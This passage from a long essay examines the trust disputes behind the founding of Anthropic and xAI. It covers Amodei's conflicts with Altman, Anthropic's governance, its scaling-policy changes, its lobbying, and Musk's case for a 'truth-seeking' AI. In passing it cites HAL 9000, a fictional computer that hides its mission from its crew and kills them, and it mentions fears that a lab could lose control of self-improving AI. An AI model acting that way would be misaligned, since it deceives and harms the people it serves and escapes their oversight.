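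The two promises do not strictly contradict each other, since Brockman and Sutskever could have had the power to remove the head of the lab without running it themselves. But Amodei had reason to feel misled, because people who can dismiss the boss have considerable control over him. The promise to Brockman and Sutskever fits what they had told Musk a few months earlier, that nobody should control an AGI lab unless others could take that control away. Altman seems to have offered each side the assurance it most wanted, which is the habit Hao describes. Hagey and Jin do not include a response from Altman, and the story depends on people's memories of two or three conversations.

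### The Microsoft deal and GPT-3's first customers

Amodei's next complaint concerned Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. He wanted to protect the charter's merge-and-assist clause, OpenAI's promise to give way to another lab. The most likely way to honour it was to let that lab acquire OpenAI, so he insisted that Microsoft have no right to block an acquisition. This was sensible, since an investor with that right could stop OpenAI from keeping its promise.

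The two Chinese summaries of Roose's article differ on what happened next. In 龙's version, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused, and Amodei concluded that Altman had either given in to close the deal quickly or never raised the matter. In 量子位's version, Altman agreed to handle the request, then failed to get it into the contract and let Amodei believe he had discussed it with Microsoft. Amodei accuses Altman of lying, and Altman says he doesn't remember the dispute. The contract could show whether Microsoft had a veto, but not what Altman had asked for or what he told Amodei.

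Before OpenAI began training GPT-3, Amodei's safety team worried that the model might turn out to be AGI, and this delayed Microsoft's investment by months, according to Z Finance. GPT-3 wrote fluent text but was nowhere near AGI. Still, the delay suggests that the team's concern was sincere, since it held up money that their own research needed.

In 2020 OpenAI let selected customers test GPT-3. Amodei, who worried about misuse, asked Altman for a list of those it had approved, and Altman sent one. Amodei later said that he had come across a longer list, which Altman hadn't mentioned, and he suspected that managers were bypassing the review process to get the product to market. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since the list could have grown during the test. Neither Chinese summary includes Altman's side.

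In 2020 Altman met the rapper Kanye West and suggested letting him try GPT-3. West had just posted a video in which he appeared to urinate on a Grammy award. Clark, OpenAI's policy director, objected, and OpenAI did not give West access. Amodei's circle reasonably saw Altman's suggestion as poor judgement, but the outcome also shows that Clark could still overrule Altman on who got access to a model.

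### The fight over the language-model project

Some of the fights had little to do with safety. Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, had laid the groundwork for the GPT models, and Brockman wanted to join the work. Amodei, the research director, wanted him kept out of it entirely. Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Amodei on his behalf.

Brockman had recruited Daniela Amodei to OpenAI, and by this time she was leading the language project with Radford. She told Brockman he couldn't work on it. When Altman asked her whether Brockman could join in some way, she offered to step down rather than accept him, and Altman asked her to stay. At a staff meeting, Dario Amodei then listed his reasons for keeping Brockman out, among them that Radford didn't want to work with him. The Amodeis succeeded in keeping Brockman off the project, but Radford was mortified, Hagey and Jin write, because he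 felt that the executives were using his preferences to fight one another.

This dispute was about who controlled the company's most promising research. Hagey and Jin report no safety argument against Brockman in it, and they portray Altman as looking for a compromise. The dispute could still be connected to safety, since whoever ran the language project would have a large say in how carefully OpenAI developed it.

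Amodei also cared about credit. He was annoyed that Brockman had gone on a podcast to discuss the charter, because Amodei had contributed more to it than Brockman had. In 2018, Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei was angry to learn that the slides were for a meeting with Barack Obama that nobody had invited him to.

The following year Amodei asked for a promotion to vice-president of research. In November 2019 Altman emailed the board that Amodei would report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Altman added that Amodei had promised to stop disparaging colleagues' projects he didn't believe in. Altman probably wouldn't have told the board about this promise unless colleagues had complained, and he probably wouldn't have addressed publicity in the same email unless Amodei cared about it.

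### The break of 2020

In a conference room a few months later, Altman accused both Amodeis of working against him by getting colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another senior executive, so Daniela Amodei fetched her, and the executive said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis started shouting at him.

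If this happened as Hagey and Jin tell it, Altman either invented a source or contradicted himself within minutes, in front of witnesses. But the siblings' denial doesn't settle whether they had been campaigning against him. They had an unusually close connection to the board because Daniela Amodei's husband, Karnofsky, had sat on it. Altman might well have worried about what directors were hearing from their families.

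By March 2020 the executives were getting on so badly that Altman asked them to write reviews of one another. Brockman wrote a long one accusing Daniela Amodei of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman, who had read it beforehand, called it "tough but fair". She rebutted it point by point, and the argument became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review. The processes he objected to may have included checks that her side considered necessary for safety.

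By then the Amodeis had gathered a circle of sympathetic researchers, whom colleagues called "the pandas", who talked in private Slack channels and used their own safety jargon. A former colleague told Roose that Dario Amodei used to say OpenAI must do something because it was morally right. The colleague said "because of safety" had become a shortcut for winning any argument, since anyone who disagreed with him then seemed not to care about safety. OpenAI's managers suspected him of using the word to gain control over decisions, while he believed they would override any safety measure that cost money.

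Amodei had been thinking of leaving since at least 2019. In an email to colleagues that year, he wrote that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure would probably override it. He considered moving to DeepMind, OpenAI's original rival. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who worked with him on how models improve with size, suggested taking the safety-minded people and starting a company instead.

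In 2020 Amodei gave Altman a list of conditions for staying. The most important, in Roose's account, was that the safety team, which Amodei led, have a veto over new products. Hagey and Jin report two others. When Altman came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would do so only if he reported directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman.

These conditions are some of the best evidence of what Amodei wanted. He didn't ask OpenAI to return Microsoft's money or stop selling access to its models, so he would apparently have accepted a commercial OpenAI if he could have stopped dangerous releases. But every condition would have given him more power. Brockman and Sutskever's 2017 objection to Musk's terms applies here too, although less strongly, because a veto over releases would let Amodei stop the company but not direct it. According to 龙, he also expected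 Altman to refuse and hoped the demand would force a compromise, so he may have been willing to settle for less.

The group prepared to leave while it was still negotiating. Its seven members had a secret Slack channel called "BATNA", a business-school abbreviation for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", where they discussed which researchers to take, where to find money and how many chips they would need. When it was clear that Altman would not meet the conditions, they hired lawyers to negotiate what they called "The Divorce", and Daniela Amodei led the talks for them.

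Under the terms, they had a few weeks to recruit OpenAI staff and then could not poach anyone for a year. They could also take some internal research documents. It is hard to see why OpenAI would let a future competitor do this if it thought the group was merely stealing its research, though it may just have wanted a quick and quiet exit.

Amodei announced the departures at an online meeting of the whole company that December. Clark typed "I love you all" into the chat, and moments later OpenAI removed all seven from the call, having also cut off their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops. A few hours later they held their first meeting as a new company. They wanted to call it Sparrow Systems, but somebody already owned the web address. The name came from a fable by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which sparrows look for an owl to help them before working out how to control one.

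*Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a forum discussion from the time, lists others who left over the next two months, including the GPT-3 researchers Tom Brown and Ben Mann and the philosopher Amanda Askell. Hagey and Jin count nearly a dozen departing employees besides the two Amodeis.

### The memo on market and public-good companies

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo dividing AI companies into two types. A "market" company expects to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. He put OpenAI in this group. A "public-good" company does safety research and works on the dangers and opportunities that AGI will bring. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

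The distinction rests on a familiar argument from economics. Customers pay for a product that helps them, so a company can expect a return from making it better. Research that makes everyone's AI safer also benefits competitors and people who never buy anything, so a company that depends on sales will tend to do too little of it. On this view, OpenAI would have neglected safety even under an honest chief executive.

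Altman could have answered that OpenAI was already a mixture, with a non-profit board in control and a cap on investors' profits. The 75/25 ratio is also vague. Hagey and Jin don't report whether Amodei meant staff, money or something else, and a company might assign three-quarters of its researchers to safety while spending most of its money on training models to sell. If the market quarter has to pay for the rest, a lab that wants to stay at the frontier will need that quarter to grow very large.

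Amodei wrote the memo after deciding to leave, at about the time his group was free to recruit OpenAI's staff, so he may have written it partly to attract them. But its main complaint matches the one in the email he sent colleagues in 2019, before he had a company to recruit for.

### The objection that they had built GPT-3 themselves

Amodei and his co-founders had done as much as anyone to make OpenAI powerful. In 2017 he circulated a 26-page essay on the "Big Blob of Compute", arguing that a machine's intelligence depends mostly on scale. The essay helped turn OpenAI towards large language models. His team then worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more size, data and computing power. Its members also developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3.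 OpenAI later built ChatGPT on this work.

Critics object that people who considered Altman unfit to control AGI should not have spent their years at OpenAI bringing him closer to it. Amodei had considered resigning in 2017 and believed in 2019 that Altman had deceived him about Microsoft, yet his team went on to finish GPT-3 with Microsoft's backing, even though they had feared the model might be AGI. Some OpenAI employees make the same accusation about the Amodeis' later career, privately calling them power-hungry "virtue signallers" who warn about AI while speeding it up.

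The founders reply that scaling and safety were parts of one research programme. In a March 2022 interview excerpted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, Amodei said that at OpenAI they had been trying to make a focused bet on "basically scaling plus safety". If AGI will come from very large models, safety researchers need to study them, since small models may not have the same faults. Hao partly supports this. She writes that scaling laws, code generation and reinforcement learning from human feedback all began as safety projects, and that many people in the safety camp later felt Altman had twisted their work into something opposed to their values.

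The charge of hypocrisy is too strong, because Anthropic's founders could also distinguish between training a model and releasing it. Hao describes Amodei's position as accelerating the development of AI while limiting its adoption. That fits his disputes at OpenAI, where he didn't try to stop GPT-3 but wanted to know who was using it and asked for a veto over products.

The charge of poor judgement is harder to answer. The distinction between training and release only helps if careful people control the release, and at OpenAI Altman had the final decision. By 2019 the company had outside investors and needed billions of dollars more, so the founders could have predicted that it would sell whatever Amodei's team built. GPT-3 was also about ten times the size of any comparable earlier model, and its success showed rivals that larger models worked better. The founders are partly responsible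 for when this happened, even though someone else would probably have tried it eventually.

### Which causes are documented

Amodei's objections on grounds of safety and commerce are well documented. He wrote the December 2017 email, the 2019 email and the exit memo before he left, and the first two before he had any company to promote, so it is very unlikely that the founders invented the safety explanation afterwards to attract staff and investors. The wish for status is also documented in Altman's email to the board, but in Altman's wording of what Amodei had agreed to.

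The charge that Altman was dishonest has less documentary support, though it was probably Amodei's main reason for leaving. The accounts of the conflicting promises, the merge-and-assist dispute and the longer customer list come mainly from Amodei's side. Amodei did start recording occasions when he thought Altman had misled him. Such notes are better evidence than memories recounted six years later, but they still record only one man's impression. The conference-room quarrel is stronger evidence because a fourth person was there and, by Hagey and Jin's account, contradicted Altman to his face. Sutskever, who was not part of Amodei's group, made similar complaints about Altman in memos to the board in 2023. His complaints make a pattern of dishonesty more believable but don't confirm any particular incident from Amodei's time.

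OpenAI's counter-charge that Amodei used safety to gain power also rests mostly on recollection, and most of the people who make it are anonymous. The best evidence for it is the list of conditions he set for staying, but someone who sincerely believed that Altman would release a dangerous model might have asked for the same things.

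## Anthropic's claim to be the more trustworthy lab, from 2021 to 2026

For its first few years, Anthropic told the public almost nothing about the quarrel with OpenAI. When it announced on 28 May 2021 that it had raised $124 million, Dario Amodei described its goal as building "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and deploying them in ways that benefit people, but did not mention OpenAI.

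The agreement not to disparage each other may explain some of this reticence. The new company also had no product to compare with OpenAI's, and its only formal commitment was the purpose stated in its legal papers. Willison (2026) quotes the 2021 version, in which Anthropic promised to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced this with "for the long term benefit of humanity". Neither version defines responsible development, so the change removed no safeguard.

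### How the founders retold the story

In March 2023 Anthropic published *Core Views on AI Safety*, a long essay that justified the company's existence by how dangerous AI could be. The company's founders thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution had, and they weren't confident it would go well. They argued that some dangers appear only in large models, so safety researchers need large models to study. The essay covers much of the founding argument but leaves out the claim that the leading developer is untrustworthy.

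By late 2024 Amodei was talking more about trust. That November he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision", and that people who disagree should leave with colleagues they trust. He denied that the group had left because of the Microsoft deal, although its terms had been one of his grievances against Altman. A month later the company released *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation in which the co-founders described starting a company as a duty they hadn't much wanted. They may well have been reluctant, although they had prepared thoroughly to start it.

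In another interview, Amodei attacked the character of OpenAI's leaders more directly. According to The Decoder, he said he had lost trust in their sincerity and that someone who works for a person "whose motivations are not sincere" is just contributing to "something bad".

The founders emphasized safety again when Anthropic sold shares to the public. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). On 19 November 2026, hours before trading began, Daniela Amodei told an audience at Nasdaq that Anthropic was "an unusual company" and stressed its safety-first culture. Her brother Dario promised to take whatever time was needed to keep its systems safe and under human control. He also said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, according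 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026).

### Did Amodei replace safety with trust?

Five months before the share sale, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Amodei what had really happened at OpenAI. In the full transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that he and his colleagues had disagreed with OpenAI about safety, but that this alone was "not sufficient to leave", because people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said he left because he thought OpenAI's leaders were dishonest and had motives other than the ones they gave. He saw no point in arguing "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". Some headlines presented his answer as a new story, in which he had left over trust and not over safety, but the transcript doesn't support that reading.

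Bloomberg also released a three-minute clip, *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026). The editors kept the line about safety disagreements but cut the sentence before it, in which Amodei conceded that Anthropic faces difficult issues every day without knowing whether it is making the right decision.

Amodei did not drop safety as a reason, and he had made the same point about trust before, but his emphasis has shifted since 2020. In his emails of 2017 and 2019 and his exit memo, he wrote about arms races, commercial pressure and the kind of company OpenAI was becoming. In 2026 he talked mostly about dishonest people. He may have felt freer to accuse people of dishonesty after he left. That accusation also suits Anthropic better now. Amodei once wrote that the ideal lab would be three-quarters "public good" and one-quarter "market", and Anthropic took in about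 $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its leaders can still argue that they are honest, but they can no longer easily argue that commerce corrupts a lab.

Amodei also told Chang that he trusts some competitors. He has known Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for 15 years, and he said their companies swap safety ideas "all the time". His accusation is therefore specific to OpenAI's leaders. Altman and Musk, by contrast, started OpenAI because they feared what Hassabis might do. Amodei isn't a neutral judge of Google, which is one of Anthropic's largest backers and sells it computing power.

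He has also said that Anthropic's safety work makes commercial pressure even harder to bear, and that he thinks Anthropic does more of this work "than other companies" (Fortune, 2025).

### The "healthy alternative"

Anthropic turned its founding story into a brand strategy. To Vima reports that staff understand the strategy as presenting the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and that Amodei has likened OpenAI and others to tobacco companies knowingly selling a harmful product. In messages to colleagues, he called a $25 million donation by Brockman to a pro-Trump political committee "evil" and compared the lawsuit between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin. His contempt is probably sincere, since he was writing to colleagues rather than customers, as well as commercially useful. The tobacco comparison is awkward for Anthropic, though, because cigarette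 makers also sold "light" brands as the healthier choice.

Anthropic took the strategy to the public in February 2026 with commercials during the Super Bowl, after OpenAI had decided to put advertising in ChatGPT. In the commercials, people asked for advice and got a sales pitch in the middle of the answer. The commercials promised that Claude would have no ads, but didn't name OpenAI.

Altman replied on X that they were funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI had said it would keep advertising separate from ChatGPT's answers. He added that Anthropic sells "an expensive product to rich people", whereas advertising would let OpenAI serve billions of people who can't afford a subscription.

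He was right about the depiction. Anthropic mocked OpenAI for something OpenAI had promised not to do, even though Anthropic's main charge against OpenAI's leaders is dishonesty. But Anthropic can defend the satire as a warning about where advertising leads, and Amodei gave Chang a serious version of that argument. He said that a company that depends on advertising wants people to spend as many minutes as possible with its product, while business customers pay for useful models and care about long-term trust. He thought selling to businesses would spare Anthropic many conflicts between its values and its income, though not all of them. One such conflict was already under way with a customer that had more power over Anthropic than any advertiser.

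### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic had been supplying Claude to the US Defense Department under a contract worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The department also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems. Within hours Altman announced that OpenAI would do classified work for the department.

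Amodei then wrote the Slack post in which he called OpenAI "mendacious" and described "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman". He connected the dispute over a military contract to the story of Anthropic's founding. OpenAI answered that its own contract limited the same two uses and that it had asked the government to offer those terms to every lab. Altman conceded a few days later that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI renegotiated the wording on surveillance. Amodei apologized for the tone of his post after it leaked.

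The refusal is the best costly signal in Anthropic's record. The department had made its threat before Anthropic refused, and a company that cared only about money would have signed. Anthropic told a court that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

In the end Anthropic probably lost much less. Amodei told Chang that revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and the publicity may have attracted some customers. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. (Anthropic had brought a second case in an appeals court in Washington, so the ruling may not have ended the matter.) But nobody at Anthropic could have counted on any of this in February, so the episode is good evidence that the company will accept losses over how a customer uses its models.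 It is weaker evidence that the company would refrain from building a dangerous model.

### Holding models back

Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Singh (2026) writes in *Anthropic* that the founders withheld Claude because they feared starting a race, and that OpenAI started one anyway.

If Altman did hurry ChatGPT out after hearing about Anthropic's chatbot, Anthropic contributed to the race even without releasing it. Holding the chatbot back still counts in Anthropic's favour, because the founders gave up the chance to be first. It is unclear how much they thought they were giving up, since few people in mid-2022 expected chatbots to become so popular. By Singh's account, the founders have told investors they would make the same decision again, which is easier to say now that the company is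 worth more than a trillion dollars.

In 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from general release because the model was so good at finding security flaws, including 271 new ones in the Firefox web browser. Amodei told Chang that this had hurt the company commercially. It probably did, though Anthropic was short of computing power at the time, and a company that can't serve all its customers loses less by holding back a model.

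Amodei also said that Anthropic had cut off access to its models in China, which cost the company several hundred million dollars when that was a significant part of its revenue. This too was a real sacrifice, but it fits his long-held view that the United States must stay ahead of China, so it is better evidence of his convictions about geopolitics than of caution about AI.

### Who can overrule the founders

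Amodei and his colleagues left a lab whose chief executive they could not overrule, so it is fair to ask who can overrule them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Its more unusual safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's business partners hold mainly non-voting shares, which limits the control of backers such as Google.

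Shortly before the share sale, Anthropic issued a single share of a special class to a company that its seven founders own together. The share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.

Anthropic's board structure makes it harder for one person to become a dictator than the structure Musk proposed for OpenAI in 2017. Musk would have appointed a majority of the board by himself, while Anthropic's founders share their vote and elect only a minority.

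However, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a blogger who often criticizes the labs, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of stock, which votes only on certain matters. The trust is therefore most secure when founders and staff disagree, but they might easily agree on a risky decision, since both own shares and most employees joined a company whose founders they admired. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks "like a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and he expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, with the trust taking over only if enough of them leave.

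The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their stake, which would reduce their personal interest in a high share price. But the pledge is revocable, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic纳斯达克上市* (2026), so it is a much weaker signal than a gift already made.

In a television interview that Rogelberg (2025) quotes, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI, and gave this as a reason for regulation. A year later, he and six colleagues took a majority of the shareholder votes in Anthropic, one of those companies.

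### The promises about the frontier and about stopping

Anthropic never published its most disputed commitment. In its early years, many people who worked on AI safety believed that Anthropic would stay slightly behind the most capable models, so that it could study the dangers without speeding up the race. Some said its leaders had told them so privately. *Core Views* encouraged this belief with its explanation of why Anthropic held back some research: "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

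A month after that essay, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had pitched investors on a plan to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Anthropic told them that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and said the model beat its competitors on most common tests.

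Anthropic's defence is that safety research needs the most capable models, and that *Core Views* promised only that it would be "thoughtful" about demonstrating new capabilities. By the published wording, it broke no promise. But it was talking to safety researchers about restraint while talking to investors about a lead that nobody could close. This is uncomfortably similar to what its founders complain Altman did, which was to tell different people what they wanted to hear.

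The company has since stopped being coy about its position. Amodei told Chang that "we're very far ahead right now on model quality".

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic sorted AI models into safety levels by how much harm they could do, and set out the protections each level would require. It promised that if its models became too dangerous for the protections it had, it would stop training more powerful ones until the protections caught up.

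Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026. (虎嗅网 dates the change to 2025.) Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, said that stopping would not help anyone. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic, acknowledged pushing for the change. Anthropic instead promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks. It also said it would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

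Kaplan could be right. If competitors kept going at the same speed, a pause by one lab would remove only the danger that lab would have added, and it might let a less careful lab take the lead. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it adopted the promise and already had serious competitors. A promise to stop is most valuable when rivals are close behind, because that is when a lab will least want to keep it.

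The change also resembles what Amodei predicted for OpenAI in 2019, when he wrote that commercial pressure would probably override its progress on safety. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in the month of the new policy he admitted that Anthropic struggles with that pressure.

### Lobbying

Anthropic's lobbying matters more now that the company has dropped its promise to stop development. It can still ask governments to slow every lab down, even if it won't slow down alone.

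Anthropic's earlier record on AI regulation compares well with OpenAI's. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes that would weaken the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. The next year Anthropic endorsed a milder California law, SB 53, and opposed an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

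In October 2026 a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would not require outside evaluators to have a licence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger than a competing bill, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

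Anthropic answered that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would revise the wording. Careless drafting might explain why the bill overrode so many laws, but not why it made blocking a model so difficult. In November Amodei publicly proposed tougher rules, including government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. Anthropic's choice of which provisions to defend when Congress starts removing them will be better evidence of what it wants.

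### The race to the top

Anthropic answers most of these criticisms with the "race to the top", the thesis that a careful, commercially successful lab will push its rivals to compete on safety. If this is true, staying at the frontier helps make the whole industry safer, and a pause would give up that influence.

In his interview with Chang, Amodei gave two reasons a rival might follow Anthropic's lead. The rival may see something good and want to do it too, as he thinks happened when other labs took up interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Or it may follow because it would look bad otherwise. He argued that once most of the industry is doing the right thing, even untrustworthy companies have little choice but to join in. He said that being the leading company lets Anthropic pull the others along, and that some "copy us while they're attacking us".

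The best evidence for the thesis is the spread of safety policies. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies, and SB 53 later made them compulsory for the largest developers in California.

But the non-profit now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had also helped to develop the idea and was promoting it to several labs. The British government had asked companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. So OpenAI and Google might have adopted something similar without Anthropic's example, perhaps a little later.

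Interpretability is also a mixed example. In 2024, Google DeepMind released tools that built on a technique Anthropic had made prominent the year before, but Chris Olah, the co-founder who leads this research at Anthropic, did much of his early interpretability work at Google. The influence has gone both ways, which is what Amodei means when he says that he and Hassabis inspire each other. It is hard to attribute that influence to Anthropic's commercial success.

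Rivals have mostly copied Anthropic where it was easy, as with publishing a framework. No other large lab has given outside trustees the power to elect most of its board, and OpenAI went ahead with advertising despite the commercials. In the Pentagon dispute, OpenAI insisted that its contract contained the same two limits. This looks like the reluctant imitation Amodei described, in which a rival adopts a standard to avoid looking worse. But OpenAI also accepted the Pentagon's business while the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for defending those limits, which must have made it easier for the government to punish the next company that refuses.

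Competition can also lower standards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax some safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protections. Anthropic gave up its promise to stop partly because its competitors had made no such promise. The thesis holds only if Anthropic's example raises standards more than competition lowers them, and nobody has measured either effect.

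The most recent evidence is ambiguous. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed him, according to Axios. If their support helps pass a law, Anthropic will have achieved more through its influence than a careful lab could alone. So far, they have given up nothing by backing him. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic, too, told investors that most of the slowdown would have to be industry-wide.

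### The safety movement's break with Anthropic

For most of Anthropic's history, people who work on AI safety generally supported it. Many of its first employees came from that community, and its critics there tended to see it as the least bad of the AI labs. As the share sale approached, some prominent figures publicly broke with the company.

"Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community," Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan. He said many researchers he knows consider it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day trading began, more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September.

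Adler's charge and Anthropic's claim to be the most responsible lab could both be true. If Anthropic has the most capable models and plans to use them to build their successors, it could take more precautions than anyone else and still be the first to lose control. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. He estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy about $800 billion of computing power. Commitments that large would make it expensive for Anthropic to slow down under any leadership.

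Anthropic's spokesperson answered Nolan with the race-to-the-top argument, saying that the company wanted to show it is possible to "build AI carefully and succeed commercially" and had stayed true to its vision. Amodei gave Chang a more specific defence, putting the chance of civilizational collapse at 10% to 25% and saying that Anthropic lowers it more than it raises it. His claim about Anthropic's effect depends on his own estimate of what would happen without the company, which no one can check.

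Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may be the best of the available labs and still not be good enough. In his view, the disagreement depends mainly on how hard it is to make very capable AI safe. If competent people who care about the problem can solve it with roughly the methods Anthropic already uses, he considers the company's shortcomings fixable. If the problem is much harder, he expects things to go badly whichever lab leads.

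## xAI's case against OpenAI and Google

In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out, Musk complained that OpenAI, which he had helped found as an open, non-profit counterweight to Google, had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". TheBlaze's *Elon Musk launches new AI start-up* quotes his post.

Much of this criticism was fair, since OpenAI had stopped publishing how its best models worked and Microsoft had invested roughly $13 billion. "Maximum-profit" was an exaggeration, because OpenAI still capped investors' returns and the non-profit's board could still dismiss the chief executive.

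Musk formed a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). Later that month he signed an open letter asking every lab to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. The public learned about the company in April.

### From danger to dishonesty

In an interview that Fox News broadcast on 17 April, Musk told Tucker Carlson that he would build "TruthGPT". He admitted he was starting late, but said he wanted to create "a third option" besides Google and the alliance of OpenAI and Microsoft. He repeated his charge that Larry Page of Google didn't take AI safety seriously. TechCentral also quotes him making a new charge, that OpenAI was "training the AI to lie".

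Musk used the word lying largely to mean political bias. He told Carlson he was worried that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be "politically correct". This complaint was recent. In the days after ChatGPT's release, he had called it "scary good" and grumbled that journalists were ignoring it because it was "not a far left cause". In 2015 he had objected to Google because one company might own a dangerous technology. He still believed this in 2023, but he now also objected to the opinions a chatbot expressed.

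Musk saw the two complaints as connected. At xAI's launch he cited HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew because its makers ordered it to hide the mission from them. In Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, Carlson connected them differently, arguing that an AI could control people's understanding of reality "in a really dishonest way". This is a serious worry about concentrated power, and it applies to anyone who owns a popular chatbot, including Musk, who also owned Twitter.

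Musk had little evidence that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to lie, though. He needed cases in which the company had trained it to say things the company had reason to think untrue, but he mostly pointed to answers he considered left-wing or censored. A chatbot that refuses to write something offensive is withholding an answer, not asserting a falsehood. The new charge was also easier for a rival to address than the earlier one about concentrated power, because the rival only had to build a chatbot with different opinions and didn't have to share or limit its own power.

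### The launch of xAI

xAI opened its website on 12 July 2023 with the stated goal of understanding "the true nature of the universe". Musk had recruited 11 co-founders, several of them from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, was an adviser, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI aims to find out* (2023).

On the day the website opened, Musk said in an audio discussion on Twitter that he would "press pause" on advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, NBC San Diego reported. Two days later he and his team answered questions in a second broadcast. He said that AGI was going to happen, so he could be a spectator or a participant, and that a spectator had little influence. These are the first and last steps of the founding argument, which OpenAI's founders had used eight years earlier.

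Musk also argued that xAI was freer to do the right thing because it was private, whereas Google and Microsoft had to satisfy the stock market. He suggested that anyone who could prove they were human, perhaps by paying $10, should be able to vote on xAI's future. Kyle Kosic, an xAI co-founder who had worked on GPT-4 at OpenAI, said the biggest danger of AI was that a couple of companies would monopolize it. He left xAI in 2024 and went back to OpenAI.

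### Would a truth-seeking AI preserve humanity?

Musk's most distinctive argument for trusting xAI was about the character of its AI, and if the argument worked, it would matter less whether anyone trusted Musk. He wanted to build a "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking" system. He argued that it would want to understand the universe, and would keep people around because they make the universe more interesting. He compared this to humans, who could wipe out chimpanzees but choose not to.

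Musk preferred this plan to programming morality into an AI, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that a moral goal could flip into its opposite. People who study language models call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's evil counterpart in Nintendo's games. Musk argued that facts about physics have no opposite for an AI to flip to.

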